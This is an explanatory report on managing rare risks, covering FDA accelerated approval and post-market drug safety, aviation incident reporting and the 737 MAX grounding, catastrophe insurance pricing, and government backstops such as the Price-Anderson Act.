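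*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. The FDA converted 29 of them to regular approval, companies withdrew ten, and seven remained unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The FDA had converted some of the others based on another surrogate, such as how long a cancer took to grow.

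Many of these trials also run late, because a company already selling a drug has less reason to hurry, and patients who can get the drug from a doctor have less reason to join a trial. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those approvals, trials had passed their original completion dates. Congress responded that December by letting the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and by speeding up the withdrawal of approvals.

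In its 2026 draft, the FDA prefers direct measures of benefit where feasible. Arnold & Porter suggests this could signal less enthusiasm for accelerated approval, although the draft still allows it.

### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval was that of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains and that many researchers believe helps cause the disease. Biogen ran two identically designed pivotal trials with about 3,300 patients in total, and stopped both in March 2019 when an early analysis predicted they would fail.

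When the remaining data came in, the two trials had conflicting results. In one, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, the high dose did not slow decline. If Biogen had run only the first trial, its evidence would have been a pivotal trial that passed the usual threshold and a plausible mechanism.

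In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain, and none said yes. Officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval on the basis of that surrogate. Three of the advisers resigned.

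Supporters of the decision could argue that the disease was fatal, that no existing treatment slowed it, and that some patients were willing to accept the uncertainty. But about 40% of patients on the high dose had developed swelling or bleeding in the brain, mostly without serious symptoms. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year and had until 2030 to finish the confirmatory trial. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Few people took it, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which will therefore not establish whether the drug worked.

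Evidence from lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, gives the surrogate somewhat more support. Lecanemab won accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval six months later, after a trial in about 1,800 patients found that it slowed decline by 27%. The difference was 0.45 points on the same 18-point scale, and doctors still disagree about whether patients would notice it.

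## How dangers are found and acted on after approval

A drug can pass well-run trials and still have dangers that the trials were too small or too short to reveal. An airliner can also meet every rule and still have a fault that appears only in service. Regulators therefore rely on post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of safety data after a product enters use.

### The rule of three

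If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3 ÷ n after n patients without a case. The same arithmetic applies to failure-free test flights.

If two million people later take the drug, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 2,000 cases of liver failure. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 patients without a case.

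Many drugs have much less evidence behind them. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in such a trial. The rule of three also assumes that a single case would stand out. Many older patients have heart attacks whatever drug they take, so researchers have to detect an increase in the number of heart attacks, which usually requires far more patients.

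### How often new dangers emerge

Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one safety event. These events were three withdrawals, 59 public safety communications and 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent warnings on an American drug label. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, according to Fricker, a medical reporter. The FDA mostly responded by telling doctors and patients more about the risk, and very rarely removed the drug.

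Newer studies report higher rates of safety actions, mainly because they include milder warnings. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label. At most 12 drugs (23%) had a boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal, the events that Downing's team counted. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases approved from 1999 to 2018. Of these, 69% also had later safety changes to their labels, but only 14.5% had serious ones.

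### Reports of side effects

Patients, doctors and companies send the FDA reports of suspected side effects. It had been processing about 6 million reports a year, on everything it regulates from medicines to animal food, in seven databases. In March 2026 it began moving these databases into one system, which publishes reports as they arrive instead of every three months.

The law requires FDA to screen the reports every two weeks and to publish a quarterly list of possible new risks. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a listing means only that the agency is looking into the matter. The reports cannot show how common a side effect is, because many cases go unreported and nobody counts how many people took the drug without trouble. They are most useful for detecting rare and striking harms, such as liver failure in a healthy young adult.

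The system also depends on manufacturers passing on the reports they receive, which a better database cannot ensure. The FDA warned Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, over three unreported deaths, according to PharmTech (2026).

### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 as easier on the stomach than older drugs. A trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis supported that claim in 2000. But patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen must have protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

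Reports of side effects also did not settle whether Merck's painkiller caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug. At the time, the FDA could not order a company to change a label, and it negotiated with Merck for more than a year before a warning appeared in April 2002.

Merck was running a trial to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel when it found that patients on the drug had about twice as many heart attacks and other clotting problems as those on placebo. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck and the FDA had both seen signs of this risk four years before the withdrawal, but no one was required to run the trial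 that would have explained them.

The case caused a public outcry. Congress responded in 2007 with a law directing the FDA to build a national system for finding drug risks in health care data, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. The law also let the agency require safety studies and label changes.

### Searching medical records

In 2008, the FDA launched Sentinel, a system for monitoring the safety of approved drugs. Insurers and health systems keep their own records and run the FDA's queries on them. The agency can then compare patients who started one drug with similar patients who started another. This lets it measure how often side effects occur, which it cannot learn from side-effect reports.

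In November 2026 the FDA used Sentinel and other evidence in ordering a warning for 12 GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic and Wegovy. The warning covers a rare condition, often called a stroke of the eye, that can permanently damage vision. A study of about 17,000 eye-clinic patients had first suggested a link in 2024. BioSpace's *FDA orders class-wide GLP-1 label update* reports that the agency found side-effect reports hard to interpret because many people on these drugs already have conditions that raise the risk.

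FDA staff then pooled 126 trials with 134,253 patients and found 15 probable cases, ten in patients on GLP-1 drugs and five in patients on placebo. That is 6.4 cases per 100,000 patient-years on the drugs and 3.8 in the comparison groups. Even with so many patients, this is weak evidence of an effect, because if the drugs had none, ten or more of the 15 cases would still fall in the GLP-1 group by chance about a quarter of the time.

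The Sentinel data, from people with type 2 diabetes, showed 32 cases per 100,000 a year among those who started a GLP-1 drug and 26 among those who started a DPP-4 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. The data showed no higher risk with GLP-1 drugs than with a third type, SGLT-2 inhibitors. Nautilus' *A Physician Explains GLP-1s’ Biggest Potential Side Effect* puts the number of Americans on GLP-1 drugs at 30 million. Six extra cases per 100,000 among that many people would be about 1,800 a year, although many users do not have diabetes and may face a lower risk.

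Seventeen months before the FDA acted, the EMA's safety committee confirmed a rare risk of vision loss from semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy (Armstrong, *EU Regulators Confirm Rare Vision Loss Risk for Novo's Semaglutide*).

Other signals turn out to be false. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked companies to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from GLP-1 labels. The agency had found no increased risk in 91 trials with 107,910 patients, and had also studied more than 2.2 million new users of diabetes drugs, according to *FDA moves to strike suicide risk warnings from 3 GLP-1s* in Becker's Hospital Review. A false warning can also do harm by putting patients off a drug that would help them.

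### From a warning to withdrawal

When a danger is confirmed but the drug's benefits still outweigh it, the FDA usually changes the label. It can also require the company to study the problem further. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the agency can order such studies under four legal authorities, including the 2007 act.

The FDA can restrict who prescribes, supplies or receives a drug that carries a serious risk if careful use can prevent the harm. Thalidomide went on sale in the United States in 1998 under an early version of this arrangement, as a treatment for a complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests.

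Companies usually withdraw a dangerous drug themselves, as Merck did, partly because they fear lawsuits. If a company refuses, the FDA must offer it a hearing. In October 2020 the agency proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, after a large trial found no benefit. It did not complete the withdrawal until April 2023. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, but secretaries have hardly ever used this power.

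A drug can also return to the market. Sales of the leukaemia drug Iclusig stopped in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots, but resumed two months later because the benefits still outweighed the risks for a narrow group of patients.

### How airlines and pilots report problems

American airlines must immediately tell the NTSB about accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. A manufacturer that confirms a dangerous defect in its product generally has 24 hours to tell the FAA. These rules don't cover many mistakes that did no damage and are known only to the crew.

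In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The FAA started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme in 1976 and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use a report against the person who sent it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

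If the FAA learns of a violation from a source other than the pilot's report, it normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Like reports of side effects, they cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because people who fear a penalty have more reason to file one.

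Companies also have to look for hazards before anyone is hurt. The safety management rules in the eCFR have applied to airlines since 2015, and the FAA extended them to the main aircraft manufacturers in 2024. Companies must give employees a confidential way to report hazards.

### Accident investigation and airworthiness directives

The NTSB is separate from the FAA because the FAA's rules, certification work or air traffic controllers may have contributed to a crash. Manufacturers and airlines lend experts to an investigation, but the board alone decides the probable cause. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

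Under an international treaty, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and many do this poorly. The airline trade body IATA (2026) found that countries had properly completed only 63% of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023.

The FAA acts on known dangers mainly by issuing airworthiness directives, which can require inspections, repairs or changes to the way crews fly an aircraft. An owner who misses a directive's deadline is not allowed to fly the aircraft. The agency normally asks for public comments before issuing a directive, but an emergency directive takes effect at once. In the most serious cases, the FAA can ground every aircraft of a type.

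### The decision to keep the 737 MAX flying

Eight days after the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a stabiliser that moved without a command. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA staff had mentioned MCAS, the software responsible, in a draft but then deleted it. Most MAX pilots first learned of MCAS after Boeing described it in a message to airlines on November 10.

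On December 3 FAA staff estimated the remaining risk. They assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation. They projected that, without a fix, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the crash rate would be about one per 29 million flight hours, roughly 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

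The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software, which it expected to take until July 2019. Most of the projected crashes were expected later, when thousands of MAXs would be in service. Averaged over the fleet's life, the projection was about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of a crash among some 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until the fix would have been about 2%.

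That chance, which may have looked tolerable, depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the chance would have been over 20%. Two Lion Air crews had met the fault. One crashed, and the other needed help from a third pilot. Neither crew had seen the directive, but their experience still suggested a failure rate higher than one in 100.

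The House committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said he did not know its details and defended the decision, arguing that pilots are part of the system. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes.

The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened on Sunday, March 10, 2019. By Tuesday, authorities in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the MAX, but the FAA said that evening that it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". On Wednesday morning, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had moved in similar ways. A part from the wreckage showed that the flaps had been up, which is when MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon and kept it grounded until November 2020.

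Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe before the FAA certified it, but after certification the FAA waited for evidence that the aircraft was dangerous before grounding it. Other authorities grounded it without waiting for that evidence. Theirs was the better approach, because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, and grounding the rest for a few days would have done little harm compared with a third crash. The FAA moved faster in January 2024, when it grounded 171 MAX 9s the day after a door plug came off one in flight.

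### Why aircraft are easier to investigate and stop

Investigators can examine airline accidents one by one because there are few of them. IATA counted 51 worldwide in 2025, and wreckage and flight recorders often show what went wrong. The FDA receives millions of adverse event reports, and there is rarely evidence of what caused a particular patient's heart attack. Usually only a comparison of large groups of patients can show whether a drug was responsible.

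Drug safety also has no equivalent of the NTSB. The FDA both approves drugs and later judges whether they are too dangerous, so its staff may have to admit that the agency made a mistake. After Vioxx, some senators proposed a more independent centre for drug safety within the FDA, but Congress did not create one.

The FAA can ground a fleet within hours, while the FDA may need years to force a drug off the market. The difference is partly justified because airlines can put passengers on other aircraft, but patients may have no good substitute for a drug, and stopping it suddenly can hurt them.

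### Why flying became safer

From 2021 to 2025, airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. In 2025, they had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, and 394 people aboard died, up from 244 in 2024. The crashes of an Air India flight and a PSA Airlines flight accounted for more than three-quarters of the 2025 deaths, so the increase is weak evidence of a trend.

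The improvement in airline safety began decades earlier. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Engines, navigation, pilot training and air traffic control all improved in that time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The most convincing evidence comes from remedies for one type of accident. After the TWA crash near Dulles, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and such crashes became much rarer among American jets. In the late 1990s, the FAA and the industry began a broader effort, using shared safety data to choose which dangers to tackle first. The risk of death on American airlines fell by 83% in about ten years. It is unclear how much of that drop the effort caused,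 because nobody knows what would have happened without it and airlines were also buying newer aircraft.

Safety depends on more than the aircraft. Airlines around the world buy from the same few manufacturers, yet from 2021 to 2025 African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for airlines in North Asia, which includes China. Differences in maintenance, training, airports and government oversight probably account for much of that gap. Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, although safer airlines are also more likely to seek and pass an audit. African countries completed only 19% of the accident reports they were required to produce, so their airlines have less to learn from.

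## How insurers calculate a premium for a rare disaster

A car insurer can use millions of past claims to estimate a driver's chance of crashing. Fatal airline accidents are far rarer, and many companies want cover for disasters that have never happened to them. An insurer covering these risks still has to quote a price, and it may have to pay out many times what it collects.

### The parts of a premium

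Suppose an oil company with refineries on a hurricane-prone coast wants to insure the part of any loss between $500 million and $1.5 billion. Insurers call such a range a layer. The insurer estimates a 1 in 200 chance each year of a disaster that reaches the layer, and assumes for now that it would have to pay the full $1 billion for any such disaster.

The insurer starts with the expected loss, or pure premium, which is the probability of each possible loss times its size, summed. It adds a risk load for bearing uncertainty. One way to set the load is as a share of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results vary around their average. The premium must also cover expenses, such as salaries and brokers' commission. With a load of 10% of the standard deviation and expenses of 20% of the premium, the calculation is:

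- Expected loss: $1 billion × 0.005 = $5 million
- Standard deviation: $1 billion × √(0.005 × 0.995) ≈ $70.5 million
- Risk load: 10% × $70.5 million ≈ $7.1 million
- Premium: ($5 million + $7.1 million) ÷ 0.8 ≈ $15.1 million

The insurer divides by 0.8 because a fifth of the premium goes to expenses. *Basics of Reinsurance Pricing* (Clark, 1996), a study note for actuaries, describes this as a traditional loading for this kind of cover.

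The risk load has to cover the cost of the capital the insurer holds against a bad year. An insurer with no other business would need almost $1 billion available all year to be sure of paying. If its investors wanted a return 8 percentage points above that of a safe investment, that capital would cost about $79 million a year, more than five times the premium. At that rate, the $7.1 million load covers only about $88 million of capital. The insurer can therefore charge $15.1 million only if the same capital also backs many other policies that are unlikely to produce claims in the same year.

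The premium also depends heavily on the probability, which experts may not agree on. The table applies the same formula to three estimates.

| Yearly chance of losing $1 billion | Expected loss | Risk load | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $3.2 million | $5.2 million |
| 1 in 200 | $5 million | $7.1 million | $15.1 million |
| 1 in 50 | $20 million | $14.0 million | $42.5 million |

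Waiting does little to show which estimate is right. The chance of 40 years without a disaster is 96% if the true annual rate is 1 in 1,000 and 45% if it is 1 in 50. An insurer that thinks all three estimates equally likely should use their average rather than the middle one. The average is about 1 in 115, because the highest estimate has the most influence on it, and the premium would be $22.4 million.

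### Where the probabilities come from

Actuaries usually begin with the client's own losses. They raise old losses to current prices, add an allowance for claims that are still growing, and compare the total with the premiums of those years. In Clark's example, a reinsurer covers the part of each property loss between $100,000 and $500,000. Over eight years, the losses in this layer averaged 12.4% of the premiums the original insurer collected. Individual years ranged from zero to 45%, even though the layer had losses in nearly every year.

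This method fails for losses larger than any the client has had. If the largest past loss was $500,000, the method gives the same price for cover up to $500,000 and cover up to $1 million, so the extra $500,000 of cover is free. Actuaries call this problem "free cover".

Insurers can supplement sparse loss records with data on comparable risks. An actuary can estimate the total expected loss, then use industry figures on similar properties to work out what share falls in each layer. In Clark's illustrative figures, 44% of the expected loss on a $500,000 building falls between $100,000 and $500,000. For the layer that averaged 12.4% on past losses, this method gives 15.4%, and the actuary has to decide how much weight to give each figure.

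Credibility theory offers a formula for that decision:

Z = n ÷ (n + K)

Here n is the amount of experience, such as the number of years on record, Z is the weight given to the client's own record, and 1 − Z is the weight given to the average for similar clients. K is larger when more of the variation between clients' results comes from luck rather than from real differences in risk. If K is 15, a client with ten years of records gets a weight of 10 ÷ (10 + 15), or 40%. If that client has lost $3 million a year and similar clients have lost $8 million, its estimated annual loss is 0.4 × $3 million + 0.6 × $8 million = $6 million.

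K is very large for rare disasters. Suppose oil companies like the one in the example have an average disaster risk of 1 in 200 a year, and their true risks have a standard deviation of 1 in 400. K is then the average variance from luck divided by the variance between companies, or about 795. A record of 20 years without a disaster gets a weight of only 2.5%, which lowers the company's estimated risk from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 205. A careful company therefore cannot get much of a discount from its record alone, and has to persuade the underwriter with other evidence.

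Clark recommends measuring a client's experience by the number of claims the actuary would have expected, because using the actual number would give an unlucky client's record more weight than a lucky one's. He also says that assigning credibility is partly subjective, and that actuaries often trust a client's record because the alternatives are poor.

### Simulated disasters and exceedance curves

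For hurricanes and earthquakes, most insurers now use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible events, including ones worse than any on record. For each event, the model estimates how strong the wind or shaking would be at each insured property, how much damage it would do, and how much of that damage the policies would cover. Engineers can make a similar estimate for a machine or a factory from the failure rates of its parts. As with an aircraft's fault tree, this estimate may be far too low if the parts do not fail independently.

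The results form an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that losses will exceed a given amount. One version uses the largest single event in each year, and another uses the total from all the year's events. If 50 of 10,000 simulated years contain an event that costs the oil company more than $500 million, the annual chance of reaching its layer is 1 in 200. If ten of those years contain an event costing more than $1.5 billion, the annual chance of using up the whole layer is 1 in 1,000.

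The expected loss in the layer is the area under the curve between the two amounts. If the probability falls in a straight line from 0.5% to 0.1%, the average is 0.3%, and the expected loss is $3 million instead of $5 million. The premium drops from $15.1 million to about $9.8 million, because many disasters that reach the layer would use up only part of it.

Higher layers have smaller expected losses, but the risk load makes up a larger share of the premium. In the premium table above, it is a third of the premium at 1 in 50 and three-fifths at 1 in 1,000.

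Catastrophe models can leave out important costs. Clark's examples are fires that follow an earthquake and the higher prices of materials and labour when thousands of owners rebuild at once. Before such models were common, reinsurers often priced disasters by choosing a payback period. A reinsurer might charge $2 million a year for $10 million of cover, so that five years of premiums would cover one total loss. This method was simple, but someone still had to judge how long the payback period should be.

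### Spreading the risk

An insurer could take 1% of the oil company's $1 billion layer and 1% of 99 others like it, instead of the oil company's whole layer. It could still lose $1 billion in total, and its expected loss would still be $5 million a year. But if the disasters are independent, the standard deviation falls from $70.5 million to about $7.1 million. Each disaster would cost the insurer $10 million, and four or more would happen in the same year only about once in 600 years. With $30 million, the insurer could pay for three disasters in a year, so it would be safer than an insurer that held several hundred million dollars to cover one whole layer.

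The benefit disappears if all 100 companies have refineries on the same coast and the same hurricane destroys them. The insurer then loses $1 billion about once in 200 years, just as if it had covered one company. In most real portfolios, losses are partly correlated, and the amount of correlation can matter more than the probability of any one loss.

Reinsurance helps insurers avoid holding too many correlated risks. An insurer can pass on a fixed share of its premiums and losses, or keep the smaller losses and buy cover for a layer of losses above them. A reinsurer can then combine Florida hurricanes with Japanese earthquakes, which are unlikely to share a cause. Clark describes a "pricing paradox" in which an insurer would rather keep a risk if past losses are stable enough for a reinsurer to calculate an exact price.

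Spreading risks does not protect an insurer that underestimates the probability of disaster. If the true chance of each disaster is 1 in 50 instead of the assumed 1 in 200, the insurer with 1% of each layer collects $15.1 million a year but should expect to pay $20 million in claims. Because the same error affects every policy, selling more policies increases the expected loss.

### What underwriters charge when experts disagree

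*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reported surveys that measured how much more insurers charge when they are unsure of the odds. In one, underwriters at 43 American insurance companies priced cover for a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. Experts agreed on the probability in some versions and disagreed widely in others. The loss was either fixed at $1 million or could be anything from nothing to $2 million. The researchers asked for pure premiums, which exclude expenses and profit. The table gives the prices that the average answers imply.

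| Probability | Size of loss | Unnamed risk | Earthquake | Leaking underground tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Certain | $15,900 | $19,600 | $17,500 |
| Disputed | Certain | $24,400 | $23,300 | $27,000 |
| Agreed | Uncertain | $17,900 | $23,800 | $24,400 |
| Disputed | Uncertain | $27,000 | $29,400 | $32,300 |

The underwriters charged well above the expected loss even when they knew the probability of a loss, perhaps because they were thinking about the other risks their companies carried. For the tank of toxic chemicals, disagreement about the probability raised the price by 54%. Uncertainty about both the probability and the size of the loss raised it by 85%.

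In another survey, actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computer components that cost $100 each to repair. When each component had a 1% chance of failing independently, the median price per component was $1.05 if that probability was well established and $2 if it was disputed. When the components would either all fail or all survive, the median was $1.22 if the probability was well established and $11.11 if it was disputed. Such a batch is effectively a single risk, so disagreement about the probability should not change the expected loss if the average estimate is still 1%. Some actuaries may have suspected that the true average was higher, but only an average of about 11% would justify the median price.

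Reinsurers also charged more for ambiguous risks. For a defective product with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a loss, they wanted about 1.7 times the expected loss when the probability and size of the loss were known, and 3.4 times when both were uncertain. In interviews, they said they would probably still cover an unfamiliar risk, or one that experts disagreed about, at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they thought they were missing an important fact or could not tell how good their information was, which is reasonable when the client knows more than they do.

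The contracts behind these results were hypothetical, only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version of the warranty question, and 9% of the reinsurers replied. No competitor could take the business by offering a lower price, as happens in a real market. But all three groups charged more for ambiguity, which is fairly convincing evidence that it raises premiums, though not of how much.

Some of the extra charge makes sense for a company that has to stay solvent. *Ambiguity and insurance* models an insurer that must keep its chance of ruin low while estimates of that chance differ. It finds that, in general, the insurer needs at least as much capital for a more ambiguous set of policies, and capital costs money. But an insurer may also charge twice for the same uncertainty. One actuary in the surveys multiplied the expected loss by 1.25 and labelled this a "conf factor". An underwriter who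 doesn't know this may add another margin for the same uncertainty, and a reinsurer may add a third. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that insurers have staff record these adjustments so that others can see them.

### How an airline buys cover

An airline buys hull cover for damage to its aircraft and liability cover for injuries to passengers and people on the ground. The main "all-risks" policy excludes war, which separate insurers cover.

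Underwriters look at the airline's past claims, the value of its fleet and the amount of liability cover it wants. *Airline Insurance Market Renewal Outlook* (Hemingway and Wadhams, 2026) reports that they also study fleet performance data. Flying to the United States raises the premium because American courts award more to victims. These details matter partly because fatal crashes are so rare that a few years without one reveal little about an airline's safety.

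The airline's broker usually negotiates the price and terms with one respected insurer, known as the lead. Other insurers then take shares of the risk, often on the same terms. This saves each of them from doing a full assessment, but if the lead misjudges the risk, many of the others will make the same mistake.

Air India's policy shows how widely insurers can spread a risk. It covers about $20 billion in assets and liabilities, with a liability limit of around $1.5 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Air India insurance premium rises just 10% despite worst crash*. Tata AIG has the largest share of the policy at 45%, followed by New India Assurance with 32%, Oriental with 14% and ICICI Lombard with 7%. They pass almost 95% of the risk to reinsurers led by AIG, Axa and Allianz. If the reinsurance applies equally to every claim, the original insurers will pay about $24 million of the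 estimated $475 million in claims from the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787.

Those claims equal about 16 years of the airline's earlier premium, which was roughly $30 million a year. When Air India renewed its cover, the premium rose by only about 10%, to $33 million. The year before, the insured total had risen from $12 billion to $20 billion after a merger, while the premium stayed the same. So even after the crash, Air India was paying about a third less per dollar of cover than before the merger. Sources in the London market attributed the small increase to competition and plentiful reinsurance.

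### How large losses moved airline prices

Air India was lucky compared with many airlines. Insurers were cutting prices in 2024, but a series of large losses began at the end of that year. By the middle of 2025, estimated claims exceeded the market's net premiums for the whole year, according to Gallagher Specialty's *Airline Insurance Q&A* (2026), an interview with one of the insurance broker's executives. The destruction of a UPS cargo plane in November made insurers more determined to raise prices. Airlines with poor claims records faced high double-digit percentage increases, while those with smaller aircraft and low liability limits paid only modestly more.

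Smaller claims were also a problem. New aircraft have composite structures and advanced engines that are very expensive to repair. Some insurers told brokers that routine damage used up almost all their premiums, leaving little for a major crash. Many of these claims were too small to trigger reinsurance, so the original insurers paid them in full.

In January 2026 Hemingway and Wadhams expected premium increases to start at around 10% for airlines with clean records. By October many insurers wanted average increases of about 25%, and several wanted 50% or more from US airlines, according to Insurance Insider's *Q4 airline renewals*. About two-thirds of the world's airline policies come up for renewal in the last three months of the year. Major losses had been relatively low in 2026, but insurers argued that they had not yet made up for the previous two years.

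One bad year is weak evidence about the long-run chance of a crash, so changes in risk cannot explain price movements this large. Higher repair costs and court awards justify some of the increase. The rest probably depends on how much money insurers have lost and how much capital competing insurers have available.

### The aircraft stranded in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 400 aircraft that Western companies had leased to Russian airlines were stuck in the country. An insurer that had treated each aircraft as a separate risk would have badly underestimated its possible losses, because one government decision could lead to the loss of all of them.

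The leasing companies claimed on their own insurance, and their all-risks and war insurers disagreed about who should pay. The all-risks insurers were liable if the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons, and the war insurers were liable if the Russian government was responsible. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025) summarises the High Court's decision on 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion. The judge found that the owners lost them on March 10, 2022, when Russia banned their export, and that the war insurers had to pay.

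War premiums had already surged between 2022 and 2024 as insurers prepared for the loss. They rose again after the ruling in June 2025, but only briefly. The high premiums had attracted new insurers, which had no old claims to pay and offered lower prices to win customers. Double-digit reductions became common in 2025, even though the Russian claims were the largest loss in the history of aviation insurance. Gallagher Specialty cites market estimates of at least $6.5 billion for those claims. By October 2026 airlines were hoping for further cuts of 10–15%, despite a new conflict in the Middle East. *How aviation risk cover survived the Middle East conflict intact* (Rosanes, 2026) describes how insurers mostly negotiated extra premiums during the conflict instead of excluding the region.

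Many insurers regard the Russian loss as a freak event and believe current premiums are enough for normal events. That may be true, but war cover is valuable mainly because it pays out after abnormal ones.

The final bill is still uncertain. In spring 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed the war insurers to challenge the ruling on every ground they had proposed (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims*, 2026). The leasing companies have also claimed under the Russian airlines' own policies. Russian insurers sold those policies and passed much of the risk to reinsurers in London and elsewhere in the West (Mondaq, *Double Trouble?*). A trial over those claims began in October 2026, and the reinsurers argue that Russian law prevents the leasing companies from claiming against them directly (Law360, *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*).

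## What happens when a possible loss is too large for private insurers

Insurers could pay for the aircraft stranded in Russia, but a severe nuclear accident could cost more than ten times as much, and insurers have never agreed to cover one in full. An activity may stop without insurance, because investors, lenders and customers often require it. Governments have responded by capping companies' liability, paying part of the loss, or providing the insurance themselves.

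### What makes a risk insurable

According to *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage* (Kunreuther, 1998), before insurers will offer cover, they must be able to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it could be, and to set a premium for each kind of customer. A textbook chapter, *Ideal Requisites for Insurability*, describes the perfect risk as one where the insurer has many similar customers, their losses are accidental, and no catastrophe can occur. Customers must also be willing to pay the premium. Most insured risks meet these conditions only roughly.

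Very large risks can be hard for private insurers to cover for several reasons. There are too few nuclear reactors for premiums to build up a large fund, and one accident could exhaust it. Terrorists can attack several airliners on the same morning, so policies that looked independent produce claims together. Before 1976, nobody had tried to vaccinate 200 million Americans in a few months, so insurers had no past claims to use in estimating the lawsuits.

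The cost of capital can rule out private cover even for a very unlikely loss. Suppose insurers held $100 billion to cover an accident at any of the 95 reactors in the American nuclear scheme. If investors wanted 8 percentage points a year above a safe return, as in the refinery example, the capital would cost $8 billion a year, or about $84 million per reactor. Insurers could spread some of this cost over other business, but one accident might then leave them unable to pay their other customers.

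A government doesn't have to hold the money in advance, because it can tax and borrow after a disaster. It can also make cover compulsory, so low-risk customers can't leave the scheme.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s private insurers would offer only $60 million of liability cover for a nuclear power plant. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and limited a plant's total liability to the sum of the two. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with payments from reactor owners. Congress intended the act to last ten years but has kept extending it, most recently to the end of 2065.

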